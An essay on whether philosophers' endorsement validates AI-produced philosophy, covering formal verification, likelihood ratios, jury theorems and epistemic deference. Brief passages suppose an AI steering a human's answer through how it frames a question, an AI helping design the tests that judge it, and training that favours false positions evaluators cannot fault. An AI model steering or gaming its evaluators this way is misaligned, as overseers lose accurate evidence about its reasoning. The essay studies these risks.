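# Independent expert assessment and deference in validating AI-produced philosophy

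## What it would mean for philosophers to validate an AI's position

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now argue for positions in ethics, the theory of knowledge and most other areas of philosophy. Few of the questions involved have an answer key, so one proposed test is whether professional philosophers endorse an AI's position after reading its work. Their endorsement might validate the position, meaning that it provides evidence, based on expert judgment, that the position is correct or the argument for it is sound. It might also be mere uptake, meaning that philosophers have come to hold, use or cite the position for whatever reason. The same problem arises with human authors, but there has been less need to solve it for them.

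### Where a computer can check the work

In mathematics, readers can often do without experts' endorsement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been mathematically proven, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. Readers could therefore accept the result without trusting Alpöge or Claude, or finding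 the argument persuasive.

The programs establish that the code proves a certain formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains how this step can go wrong. Its example is a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and an equation made up of zeros is a counterexample. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

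A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from formalised premises, but not that the premises are true or that a symbol in the formula captures what people mean by "knowledge", and most of the work in philosophy lies in those last two questions. In *AI for Philosophy*, the philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier (2026) counts decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas for AI because verification is available there. For questions without determinate conclusions, Strohmaier expects AI to help find the positions that can reach a "rational equilibrium", a weaker aim than finding the true ones. As of October 2026, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem.

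Some philosophical questions can still be solved. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026), who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists several kinds: whether an argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a given judgment, and what a belief implies. Weinberg adds that most "solutions" in philosophy are the "then" halves of if-then statements, which are often left unstated. A machine might certify that if only pleasure and pain matter morally, then a lie that affects nobody's pleasure or pain is not wrong. That would not settle whether only pleasure and pain matter. For that, the obvious substitute for a proof checker is the judgment of people who have spent their careers on such questions.

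### Plans that rely on philosophers' judgment

AI-written articles have already appeared in peer-reviewed philosophy journals, as Weinberg notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026), and some developers now aim to produce much more than articles. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a working prototype of Pensatura, a system meant to supply what Clay calls "philosophy on demand" in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026). Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks that search sources, develop arguments and examine objections, then assembles an answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. Each recorded argument lists its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, which is itself open to objection. The system uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised.

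Clay's example of a customer is an AI laboratory that must decide how much its research system may do on its own authority, when the system helped design the tests used to judge it. Passing those tests is weaker evidence because of the system's involvement, and how much weaker depends on further premises about risk and justified delegation. Clay wants answers good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on a question, and asks philosophers to investigate the conditions under which Pensatura and similar systems would count as successes. The Lean component cannot supply those conditions, because they too depend on further premises.

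A second plan starts with human philosophers grading AIs on philosophical competence. Developers modify the AIs accordingly until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the "escalating ladder" in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The plan assumes that both human and AI graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

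The premise is plausible in general, since plenty of people can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write either. The post's example is the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. But most readers know Parfit's reputation before they read him, so it is hard to say how much of their confidence comes from their own judgement and how much from hearsay. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ability to recognise good work might fail at some level of competence, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly.

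Graders on the ladder are supposed to mark skill in reasoning and, as far as they can, ignore whether they agree with the answer, so that a utilitarian doesn't fail every Kantian. A high mark therefore shows that someone reasons well, but not that their conclusions are correct. Bentham's Bulldog notes that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case rising competence would never settle which of them is right. Bentham's Bulldog replies that in biology, enough competence lets one see that the theory of evolution is true. The same may hold in ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that AIs able to find the correct answers to important moral questions are possible in principle.

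The same post describes a plan from Carl Shulman that would not need philosophers' verdicts. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs on different rules of reasoning, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on questions without them. But somebody has to decide whether rules that work in forecasting or physics also work in ethics, which is a philosophical question without a checkable answer.

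Consulting people can take any plan only so far. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. On this account, philosophy partly involves extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which advanced AIs will meet all the time. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI built to avoid manipulating people will have to classify ways of dealing with them that no ethicist has considered. The case may be too complicated for a human to follow, or there may be no time to ask. Sometimes the AI can also predict that one presentation of the question would draw answer A from the human and another would draw answer B, so the answer mostly shows which presentation the AI chose.

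This makes validation more pressing, since people would want evidence about an AI's reasoning on questions they can judge before relying on it for questions they cannot. It also shows how that evidence could fail. Carlsmith adds that agreement among philosophers is no replacement for an answer key. A consensus can be mistaken, and philosophy never gets the empirical feedback that eventually shows whether a forecaster was right.

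Carlsmith also allows that some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. The aim would then be philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Endorsement would be more closely tied to that aim, but a philosopher's endorsement after an afternoon with the text would still be only some evidence of what people would endorse after reflecting properly.

### Four reasons for endorsing a view

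In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once; if tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say a half and others a third. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that it is a third. Suppose an AI produces a new argument for a third, and four philosophers endorse the conclusion.

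One of them works through the argument, tests it on versions of the story with ten wakings or a biased coin, and looks for a faulty step but finds none. This is independent assessment, because the philosopher has examined the reasons rather than relying on the AI's authority or colleagues' opinions.

Another philosopher accepts the answer because the system is known to have an excellent record in probability theory. This is deference, which means adopting a view because a source one trusts to be reliable holds it. Deference can be sensible, and most people's belief in the Riemann hypothesis is now based on it. But the deferring philosopher has not looked at the argument, and so cannot have caught a mistake in it.

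The third philosopher reads the argument carefully, finds it clear, cannot think of an objection and is convinced, but has not tested any of its steps. Being persuaded this way differs from independent assessment in what the philosopher did, but perhaps hardly at all in how it felt, so it is hard to detect by asking the philosopher.

The fourth philosopher knows that a machine wrote the text and takes it to be free of the loyalties that human parties to the dispute have built up, so every step looks a little stronger. This differs from deference, which involves judging that the source is reliable. Here, knowing the source changes how good the reasons themselves appear, and it could as easily have made them appear worse.

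A small study hints that philosophers may change their standards because AI has met them. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on work by Yibo Meng and colleagues, who had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them over three years about AI in philosophical discussion. As the participants came to recognise the formal competence of AI, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have done so because AI had met their earlier standards, or because reading so much fluent machine prose had taught them what they had valued in philosophy all along. Interviews with 16 people cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

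Philosophers who endorse an AI's position will usually do so for a mixture of reasons. They may check the steps of the argument that look doubtful, take the rest on trust and be influenced by how much they enjoy the prose.

### What exactly the philosopher endorses

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument therefore has a true conclusion, but a bad argument can have one too. So a philosopher who says "I agree with the AI about Sleeping Beauty" may accept the answer but think the argument is hopeless. Another may have already believed the answer was one third, in which case their agreement only shows what they thought before the AI made its argument. Anyone who wants to validate the AI's contribution has to ask about the argument separately, and preferably know what each philosopher thought beforehand.

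An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a panel has not refuted the AI's position if it shows only that the AI's argument is unsound.

Both kinds of validation differ from the weaker praise that philosophers give one another's work. A paper can be interesting because it is wrong in a new way. Referees recommend papers whose conclusions they reject, because the argument is original or because they think the profession ought to have to answer it, and they turn down true papers for saying nothing new. An AI-written article that gets through peer review has therefore met a standard other than truth. Marks on the escalating ladder don't measure truth either, since graders deliberately set agreement aside.

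### The argument for counting endorsement as evidence

With these distinctions in hand, the case for treating endorsement as validation can go into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Philosophers endorse the position.
2. They endorse it on their own assessment of the reasons.
3. That assessment responds to the merit of the position and its argument, and not to the presentation or the source.
4. They would usually have rejected the position had it been wrong.
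5. Their assessments are independent enough of one another to add up.

Therefore their endorsement is substantial evidence that the position is right.

A survey could establish premise 1 but little else. Premise 2 rules out deference as the explanation for a philosopher's endorsement. Premise 3 rules out the other two explanations, persuasion by presentation and reaction to the source. It can fail even when premise 2 holds, since a philosopher may examine every step personally and still judge the well-written ones less strictly. Premise 5 matters only when there are several endorsements, because experts who share a mistake will repeat it.

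The argument depends most on premise 4, and the two premises before it do not guarantee it. The argument requires philosophers' judgments to be accurate, but philosophers might examine an AI's argument honestly, respond only to its merits, and still be unable to tell a true position from a false one. The flaw might lie in an assumption that everyone in the field shares, or the question might be too hard.

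### How much one endorsement is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the endorsement if the position is true, divided by the probability of the endorsement if the position is false. To update on an endorsement, one multiplies the prior odds (the odds that the position is true, before anyone hears the verdict) by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

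Suppose an AI puts forward 100 positions, of which 30 are true, so each has a prior probability of 0.3. A panel endorses 80% of the true positions and 60% of the false ones. It therefore endorses 24 true positions and 42 false ones, and the probability that an endorsed position is true is 24/66, or about 0.36. Endorsement raises the probability by only about six percentage points. If the panel still endorsed 80% of the true positions but only 10% of the false ones, it would endorse 24 true positions and 7 false ones, and the probability would be 24/31, or about 0.77.

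| Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.81 |

All four rows start from 0.3. In the second row the panel approves every true position, but the result is hardly better than in the first because the panel also approves most of the false ones. The philosophers in the last row are so strict that they reject four in five true positions, yet their approval is stronger evidence than any other panel's. The validation argument depends on a low figure in the second column, which is premise 4 expressed as a number.

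Three of the four reasons for endorsement tend to raise that figure. A philosopher who defers to the AI completely would have endorsed whatever it proposed, so once we know what the AI proposed, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement adds no evidence. Persuasion moves the ratio towards 1 to the extent that the AI can write equally well for true and false positions. A favourable reaction to the source raises the figures in both columns, and an unfavourable one lowers them. An unfavourable reaction might make the remaining endorsements stronger evidence, as in the last row, but only if prejudice reduces endorsement of false positions more sharply than endorsement of true ones, which is not guaranteed.

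Independent assessment does not guarantee a good ratio either. Suppose specialists have worked carefully and independently on a yes-or-no question for decades and are split evenly. Half of them hold the false answer, so a specialist picks the true answer half the time, and one specialist's endorsement has a ratio of 1. A defender of validation can reply that the AI has brought a new argument, which philosophers may judge more accurately than they judged the old ones. This may well be true, particularly if philosophers who held the opposite view change their minds. But the defender would need to show it, and the history of the question is some evidence against it.

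Training can raise the false-endorsement rate even if philosophers are as careful as before. If developers adjust an AI until philosophers approve of its work, as on the first rung of the ladder, they select both for true positions and for false ones that philosophers find hard to fault. A rate measured on last year's system may therefore be too low for this year's. The rate can't be measured on open questions, because nobody knows which of the endorsed positions are false. Testers have to estimate it from texts whose faults they already know.

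## When agreement among experts adds evidence

Even if one philosopher's endorsement is decent evidence, twenty endorsements may be hardly better. Each further endorsement can multiply the existing evidence or add nothing to it. Premise 5, that philosophers' assessments are independent enough of one another to add up, assumes that each further endorsement comes close to multiplying the evidence.

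### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority decides. Condorcet's jury theorem makes two assumptions about the voters:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above a half.
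- Conditional independence: once we know which answer is correct, one voter's verdict tells us nothing further about another's.

If both conditions hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. The probability that all three are right is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 4/27, for a total of 12/27. So the majority is right with probability 20/27, slightly better than a single voter's 18/27. Large groups gain much more. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a group of 250 is right 62% of the time and a group of 10,000 is right 98% of the time.

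Adding voters makes a majority more reliable only if each voter is right more than half the time. If 10,000 independent voters were each right only 49% of the time, their majority would be wrong 98% of the time. The voters must also judge independently, because only then can their individual probabilities be multiplied. If 9,999 of them copied one voter who was right 51% of the time, the majority would also be right 51% of the time, however many more people copied that voter.

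The word "conditional" matters because competent people's verdicts should be correlated. If one good juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant probably is, so the next good juror will probably agree. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, use this example to show why nobody should expect verdicts to be unconditionally independent. Agreement among philosophers is therefore not a sign that they copied one another. The theorem requires only that nothing except the truth links their verdicts.

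The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer that does not depend on the experts' opinions. If some ethical questions have no correct answer, as Carlsmith allows, the theorem does not apply to those questions.

### How much five endorsements are worth

Suppose philosophers are right about an AI's positions 70% of the time, whether the position is true or false. Each then endorses 70% of true positions and 30% of false ones, so one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If five philosophers judge independently in Condorcet's sense, their ratios multiply:

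(7/3)^5 ≈ 69

Suppose a position has a probability of 0.3, and each of five experts is 7/3 times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If all five endorse it independently, its probability rises to about 0.97. If four of them copied the fifth, the five endorsements count as one, and the probability rises only to 0.5.

Agreement among even very poor judges can be good evidence if they judge independently. If a philosopher endorses 80% of true positions and 60% of false ones, their endorsement of a position has a likelihood ratio of only 4/3. If twenty such philosophers independently endorse the same position, the combined ratio is more than 300. Most of that increase depends on their independence, so anyone who assumes it without checking is largely assuming the conclusion.

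Real panels fall somewhere between copying and independence. A common way to describe the middle uses the correlation between any two philosophers' verdicts once we know whether the position is true. Call it ρ. It is 0 if their verdicts are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If every pair has the same correlation, a panel of n philosophers has an effective number of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

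With 20 philosophers and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. Recruiting more philosophers hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

The formula measures how steady the panel's average is. If an endorsement counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average is the share of philosophers who endorse, which varies by chance from one panel to another. For independent judges, the variance of that share is the variance of a single verdict divided by n. A correlation of ρ between judges multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because their errors cancel out less. So the share from a panel of 20 with a correlation of 0.3 varies about as much as the share from three independent judges.

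A steady average can still be wrong, and the effective number doesn't measure the judges' accuracy or determine the likelihood ratio. Suppose each of the 20 philosophers is right 70% of the time. On 30% of positions some shared influence gives them all the same verdict, and on the rest they judge separately. The correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is 3. Unanimous endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the same as endorsement by one philosopher, because when all 20 agree, the shared influence was almost certainly at work. Endorsement by three independent philosophers would have a ratio of (7/3)^3, or about 13. A vote of 14 to 6 in favour would have a ratio of nearly 900, because the 20 can only disagree when they judge separately.

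Other patterns with the same correlation give different results. For example, if the positions vary smoothly in how appealing philosophers find them, unanimous endorsement can have a ratio of about 24. The figure of 3 is therefore a useful warning against counting all 20 judgments as independent, but it can't replace knowing why they are correlated.

### Followers who would have followed anyway

Much of the philosophical debate about independence starts from *Experts* (Goldman 2001), which asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

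The reason lies in how likelihood ratios combine. If X endorses a position and then Y does, the ratio for both endorsements is the ratio for X's endorsement multiplied by

P(Y endorses, given that X does and the position is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X does and the position is false)

A blind follower of X endorses X's position whether it is true or false, so the fraction is 1/1. Goldman points out that the fraction is also 1 for a follower who agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the percentage is the same for true and false positions. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Treating this person's agreement as a further reason counts the same evidence twice, as Alexandra (2014) puts it.

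A follower's agreement adds evidence if the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom, and Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the view without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may hear X's reasons, consider objections that X never thought of, answer them and agree. In the second case Y would not hold the view without X, but would have abandoned it if one of the objections had succeeded.

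An AI that proposes a position plays the role of X. The prior probability of 0.3 was the share of the AI's proposals that are true, so it already reflects the AI's having proposed this one. Each philosopher's agreement adds evidence to the extent that they are more likely to agree with the AI when it is right than when it is wrong.

*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese by Alves and Posselt, sets out David Coady's 2006 reply to Goldman. Coady argues that people who merely repeat a weather forecast may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record repeat her prediction, a stranger has more reason to believe it. Coady thinks Goldman wrongly holds the probabilities constant when the stranger learns about the people repeating the prediction.

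The example is convincing, but it seems to fit Goldman's fraction well. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. A stranger who can't tell them apart, and who starts out undecided about the weather, should give a forecaster's prediction a probability of 70%. If someone who can tell them apart repeats the prediction, the probability rises to 90%. This follower does discriminate, because forecasters worth following are more often right. A second follower with the same knowledge adds nothing, and neither does the first if the stranger already knew the forecaster's record. Likewise, philosophers who endorse a position because they trust the AI give evidence of the AI's reliability, which adds little for people who already have that evidence.

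### Dependence without any contact

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds no support, at least among people who are equally well informed and equally rational. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the other, which Chad copies from her. If Chad considered whether Beth was reliable and whether her answer made sense, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous, and his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, Lackey would say that his answer adds no support because he was irrational and so never Beth's equal, rather than because it depended on hers.

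In Barnett's main counterexample, Dawn sexes chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people do it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, while the millions say it is male. Someone who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely. Everybody is rational, and the millions may never have met or influenced one another, but their agreement still counts as one opinion because they all use the same method.

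Barnett concludes that the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether we should have expected it. If learning Beth's answer lets us predict Chad's with certainty, his answer is completely dependent on hers and adds nothing, whether or not she influenced him. But an unpredictable answer can also add nothing. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't be certain what he will write, but his agreement shows only that he didn't roll a six, and Goldman's fraction for him is 1.

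Goldman's fraction therefore seems the better test, although Barnett's examples show how to apply it. In one, Chad copies Beth's answer and then double-checks it, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake if there is one. Suppose the five philosophers work similarly. The first judges the position alone and is right 70% of the time, and the other four start from the first one's verdict. If the first has endorsed a false position, each of the others has a 50% chance of noticing. None of them rejects a true position that the first has endorsed.

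| How the other four came to agree | Likelihood ratio of all five endorsements | Probability, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| They judged separately | 69 | 0.97 |
| They copied the first | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| They checked the first, and would miss different mistakes | 37 | 0.94 |
| They checked the first, and would all miss the same mistakes | 4.7 | 0.67 |

In the last three rows, the first philosopher influenced all the others. The third row is still almost as good as the first because each of the four had a separate chance to catch the mistake. In the fourth row, all four checked just as carefully, but three of the checks were redundant.

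Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six and who agree as rarely as that allows. They never make the same mistake, so they are right whenever they agree. The case is extreme, but people with complementary skills may come somewhat closer to it than people who trained together.

Another of Barnett's cases closely resembles that of an AI and a philosopher. Beth devises an argument and Chad finds it convincing. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him as easily with a bad argument as with a good one, his agreement adds little evidence. Barnett admits that people's reliability in philosophy is difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish, and assumes it for the sake of the example.

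### A leader whose opinion we already know

Estlund shows that voters can be influenced by an opinion leader and still be independent of each other, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Many writers on democracy have thought that such influence makes voters dependent and so rules out the theorem. In one of Estlund's examples, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are each right 60% of the time. Both are right in 36% of cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so one voter is no more likely to be right when the other is. Estlund supposes that the voters would have been right only 55% of the time if they had ignored the leader, so deference has made them more accurate in this example.

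Estlund's voters manage this by being better than chance at choosing when to follow. Someone who agrees with a leader on a random 70% of questions, when the leader is right 70% of the time, is right only 58% of the time. Two voters who follow the leader at random in this way are no longer independent, because both tend to be wrong when the leader is wrong.

This is a good answer to people who think that any influence destroys independence, but it helps less with validating an AI's position. Estlund asks whether the majority of voters is right, and for simplicity the leader doesn't vote. When an AI has proposed a position, the AI is in the leader's place. We already know its answer and want to know whether the voters' agreement should make us more confident in it. In Estlund's example, the leader and both voters give the same answer in 36 cases out of 100, and that answer is right in 26 of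 them, or 72%. The leader alone is right 80% of the time, so learning that both voters agree with the leader should make us less confident in the leader's answer.

The example is artificial, and Estlund built it only to show that deference and independence are compatible. A second example in the same paper doesn't have this odd result, but it still shows that independence between assessors is not enough. Given that the AI has proposed a position, the assessors must also be more likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false.

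### Common causes

People can make the same mistakes without following one another or a leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who are more inclined to acquit on sunny days, so that the weather as well as the truth links their verdicts. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the weather is good, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too.

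The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, unless we have evidence to the contrary, we may assume that one expert's opinion is irrelevant to another's. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field have very often learned from the same third expert or group.

Shared evidence can have a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. However good the doctors are, asking ten more would only add ten more wrong answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann call a problem "hard" if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong than right. Their version of the jury theorem assumes that opinions are independent once we fix both the truth and all the common causes. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right then approaches the proportion of problems that are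 easy, which is below 1 if any are hard.

The difference is large. Suppose 75% of an AI's positions are easy to judge, and each philosopher is right about them 90% of the time. The other 25% are hard, and each philosopher is right about them only 10% of the time. Overall, each philosopher is right 70% of the time, as before. A panel of a thousand will get nearly all the easy positions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its majority is right 75% of the time. If hard positions are equally common among the true and the false, the majority's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 7/3 for one philosopher. The majority's endorsement raises a probability of 0.3 to 0.56, and a single philosopher's raises it to 0.5, so the other 999 philosophers add six percentage points.

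Agreement among experts still adds evidence when their judgments are partly dependent. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) applies jury theorems to disputes in which more philosophers take one side than the other. It finds that as long as dependence remains moderate, even the lower limit on a group's competence is higher than the average competence of its members. This is a reason to give some weight to a philosophical majority. Premise 5 requires a stronger result, because a group can be more competent than its average member and still provide only slightly more evidence than one member would.

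### What an AI and its assessors have in common

Some shared influences on assessors' verdicts are easy to remove, at least in principle. Knowing that an AI wrote the text may push all their verdicts in the same direction. Source blinding (hiding whether the author was an AI or a human) prevents this if the assessors can't guess. Organisers can also stop assessors from discussing the text or seeing one another's verdicts until each has recorded a judgment. But assessors who work alone and don't know who wrote the text may still make the same mistakes.

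The assessors all read the same text. If a vivid example makes a false premise look obvious, it will probably do so for many of them, even if they work separately. Their agreement can still be stronger evidence than one assessor's opinion. Alves and Posselt describe two specialists who separately read the same new book and base their beliefs on it. Because each uses their own expertise to judge the book, hearing from both gives a novice more reason to believe it than hearing from one. Organisers could also give assessors differently worded versions of the argument, or only its premises and conclusion. That should reduce mistakes caused by the wording, but not those caused by the argument itself, which every assessor has to consider.

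Philosophers also share a training and a literature. In their review *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that there is a "fundamental tension" between voters' independence and their competence. For example, reading the same papers on personal identity helps philosophers avoid beginners' mistakes, but it also teaches them which assumptions nobody questions. Blinding assessors and keeping them separate doesn't remove this shared influence. Choosing assessors from different traditions might help, especially if they tend to make different mistakes, but a panel chosen purely for variety may know less about the question.

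The AI learned from much of the same literature as the philosophers assessing it. If thousands of papers share an unexamined assumption, the AI may build on it and the philosophers may accept it because both absorbed it from those papers. Treating their agreement as independent evidence would then be double counting. Hiding the author's identity doesn't solve this, because the readers already hold the assumption in the text. A developer might train a system without the literature on a particular question and see whether it reached the same position, but that system would probably be worse at philosophy.

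This link matters less when the AI's position goes against the literature. If philosophers endorse something that their training inclined them to reject, their training probably doesn't explain the endorsement, though the text may still have misled them all in the same way.

Finally, assessors may use AI themselves. If twenty philosophers working separately all ask the same chatbot for the strongest objection, and its answer omits a flaw in the text, many of them will miss it too. The risk is probably greatest when the chatbot is the system that wrote the text, since whatever caused a mistake may also prevent the system from detecting it. Source blinding can make this worse, because assessors who don't know which system wrote the text won't know to avoid consulting it. Organisers could forbid the use of AI, which is hard to enforce outside a supervised room, or ask assessors to record which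 systems they used. Assigning them different systems would help only in part, because the systems' training data will include many of the same papers.

Organisers can measure the remaining correlation in the same way as the false-endorsement rate, using texts whose faults they already know. They can plant errors in a text and count how often two reviewers miss the same one. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors and they do so independently, both will miss the same 9%. If both miss the same 20%, the correlation is about 0.5, and twenty such reviewers have an effective number of less than two. Even this may be an overestimate, because testers can plant only errors that they recognise, so the test would leave out a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares.

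## Why deferring to a better reasoner is not a second check

Premise 2 of the argument for validation is that philosophers endorse the AI's position based on their own assessment of the reasons. This can be false even if nobody is lazy or gullible. If an AI is usually right about philosophy, a philosopher has good reason to defer to its conclusions, as a patient defers to a doctor's diagnosis.

### Letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons

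In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference called preemption. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it. This reason replaces one's other reasons and "is not simply added to them", though the others don't disappear. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may still be in a hurry, but doesn't weigh the hurry against the law.

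Zagzebski takes her main argument from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Raz imagines someone who must decide whether to sell some shares and knows only that a financial expert gets such decisions right more often. The same reasoning seems to work for beliefs. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a philosopher about 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A philosopher with no special knowledge of when the AI is wrong should therefore expect to lose more correct answers than they gain by overruling it, and can match its accuracy only by following it every time.

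Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that people should often let an authority's verdict replace their own, but denies that Raz's argument shows this. An owner of shares can only sell or not sell, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. In the example above, a philosopher who always follows the AI ends up with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. One who suspends judgment whenever the two disagree ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to believe something false than to have no opinion.

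Preemption may still be a good policy for a philosopher who wants true beliefs, but it makes their agreement as useless for checking a claim as the agreement of the guru's followers in Goldman's example. Zagzebski holds that if the authority had believed something else, the follower would have had reason to believe that instead.

Keren's account of trust supports the same conclusion. Parents who trust a babysitter think they have a reason not to install cameras, and people who trust a thinker likewise see a reason not to weigh all the evidence themselves as a precaution. Keren also argues that a law can give drivers a new reason to keep left, but an authority's word can't create a good reason to believe something if the authority had none. To the extent that a belief rests on trust, it is no better supported than the belief of whoever is trusted.

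Preemption looks oddest when the philosopher and the AI already agree, a case Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose a philosopher has argued for years that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is 1/3, and then learns that a reliable AI gives the same answer. Under preemption, they should now believe it because the AI does, instead of for their own reasons. Their belief was a second opinion until they learned the AI's answer, but preemption would make it depend on that answer.

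### One reason among others

On the rival view, an authority's verdict is strong evidence, to be combined with everything else one knows. Lackey supports this view with an example in which a pastor she regards as a moral authority tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his testimony replaced all her contrary evidence, it would be rational for her to believe him. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisors instead. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe his local weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but he would conclude she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants.

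Philosophers disagree about whether an AI resembles a human expert closely enough for this debate to apply. Majszak and Sartori argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that some systems already qualify as authorities, but that users should treat their outputs as one reason among others. One of Lange's worries is that an AI's good record will lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A philosopher who thinks of an objection might then drop it.

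Lange's rule is to defer unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

In philosophy, these conditions would rule out most deference. Testers can validate a system's arithmetic much more easily than its metaphysics, and on most disputed questions some able philosopher will disagree with the system. But the third condition would apply less often if AIs became much better than any human philosopher. People may also treat success in mathematics as a reason to trust an AI on ethics, whether or not they should.

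### The reliability dilemma

Suppose a philosopher treats the AI's verdict as only one reason and carefully checks every argument. The check passes 80% of true positions and 30% of false ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.67, in favor of a position. It fails the other 20% and 70%, so a failure counts 3.5 to 1 against a position. The philosopher then combines the result with the AI's record.

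| Share of the AI's positions that are true | Probability if the check passes | Probability if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 96% | 72% |
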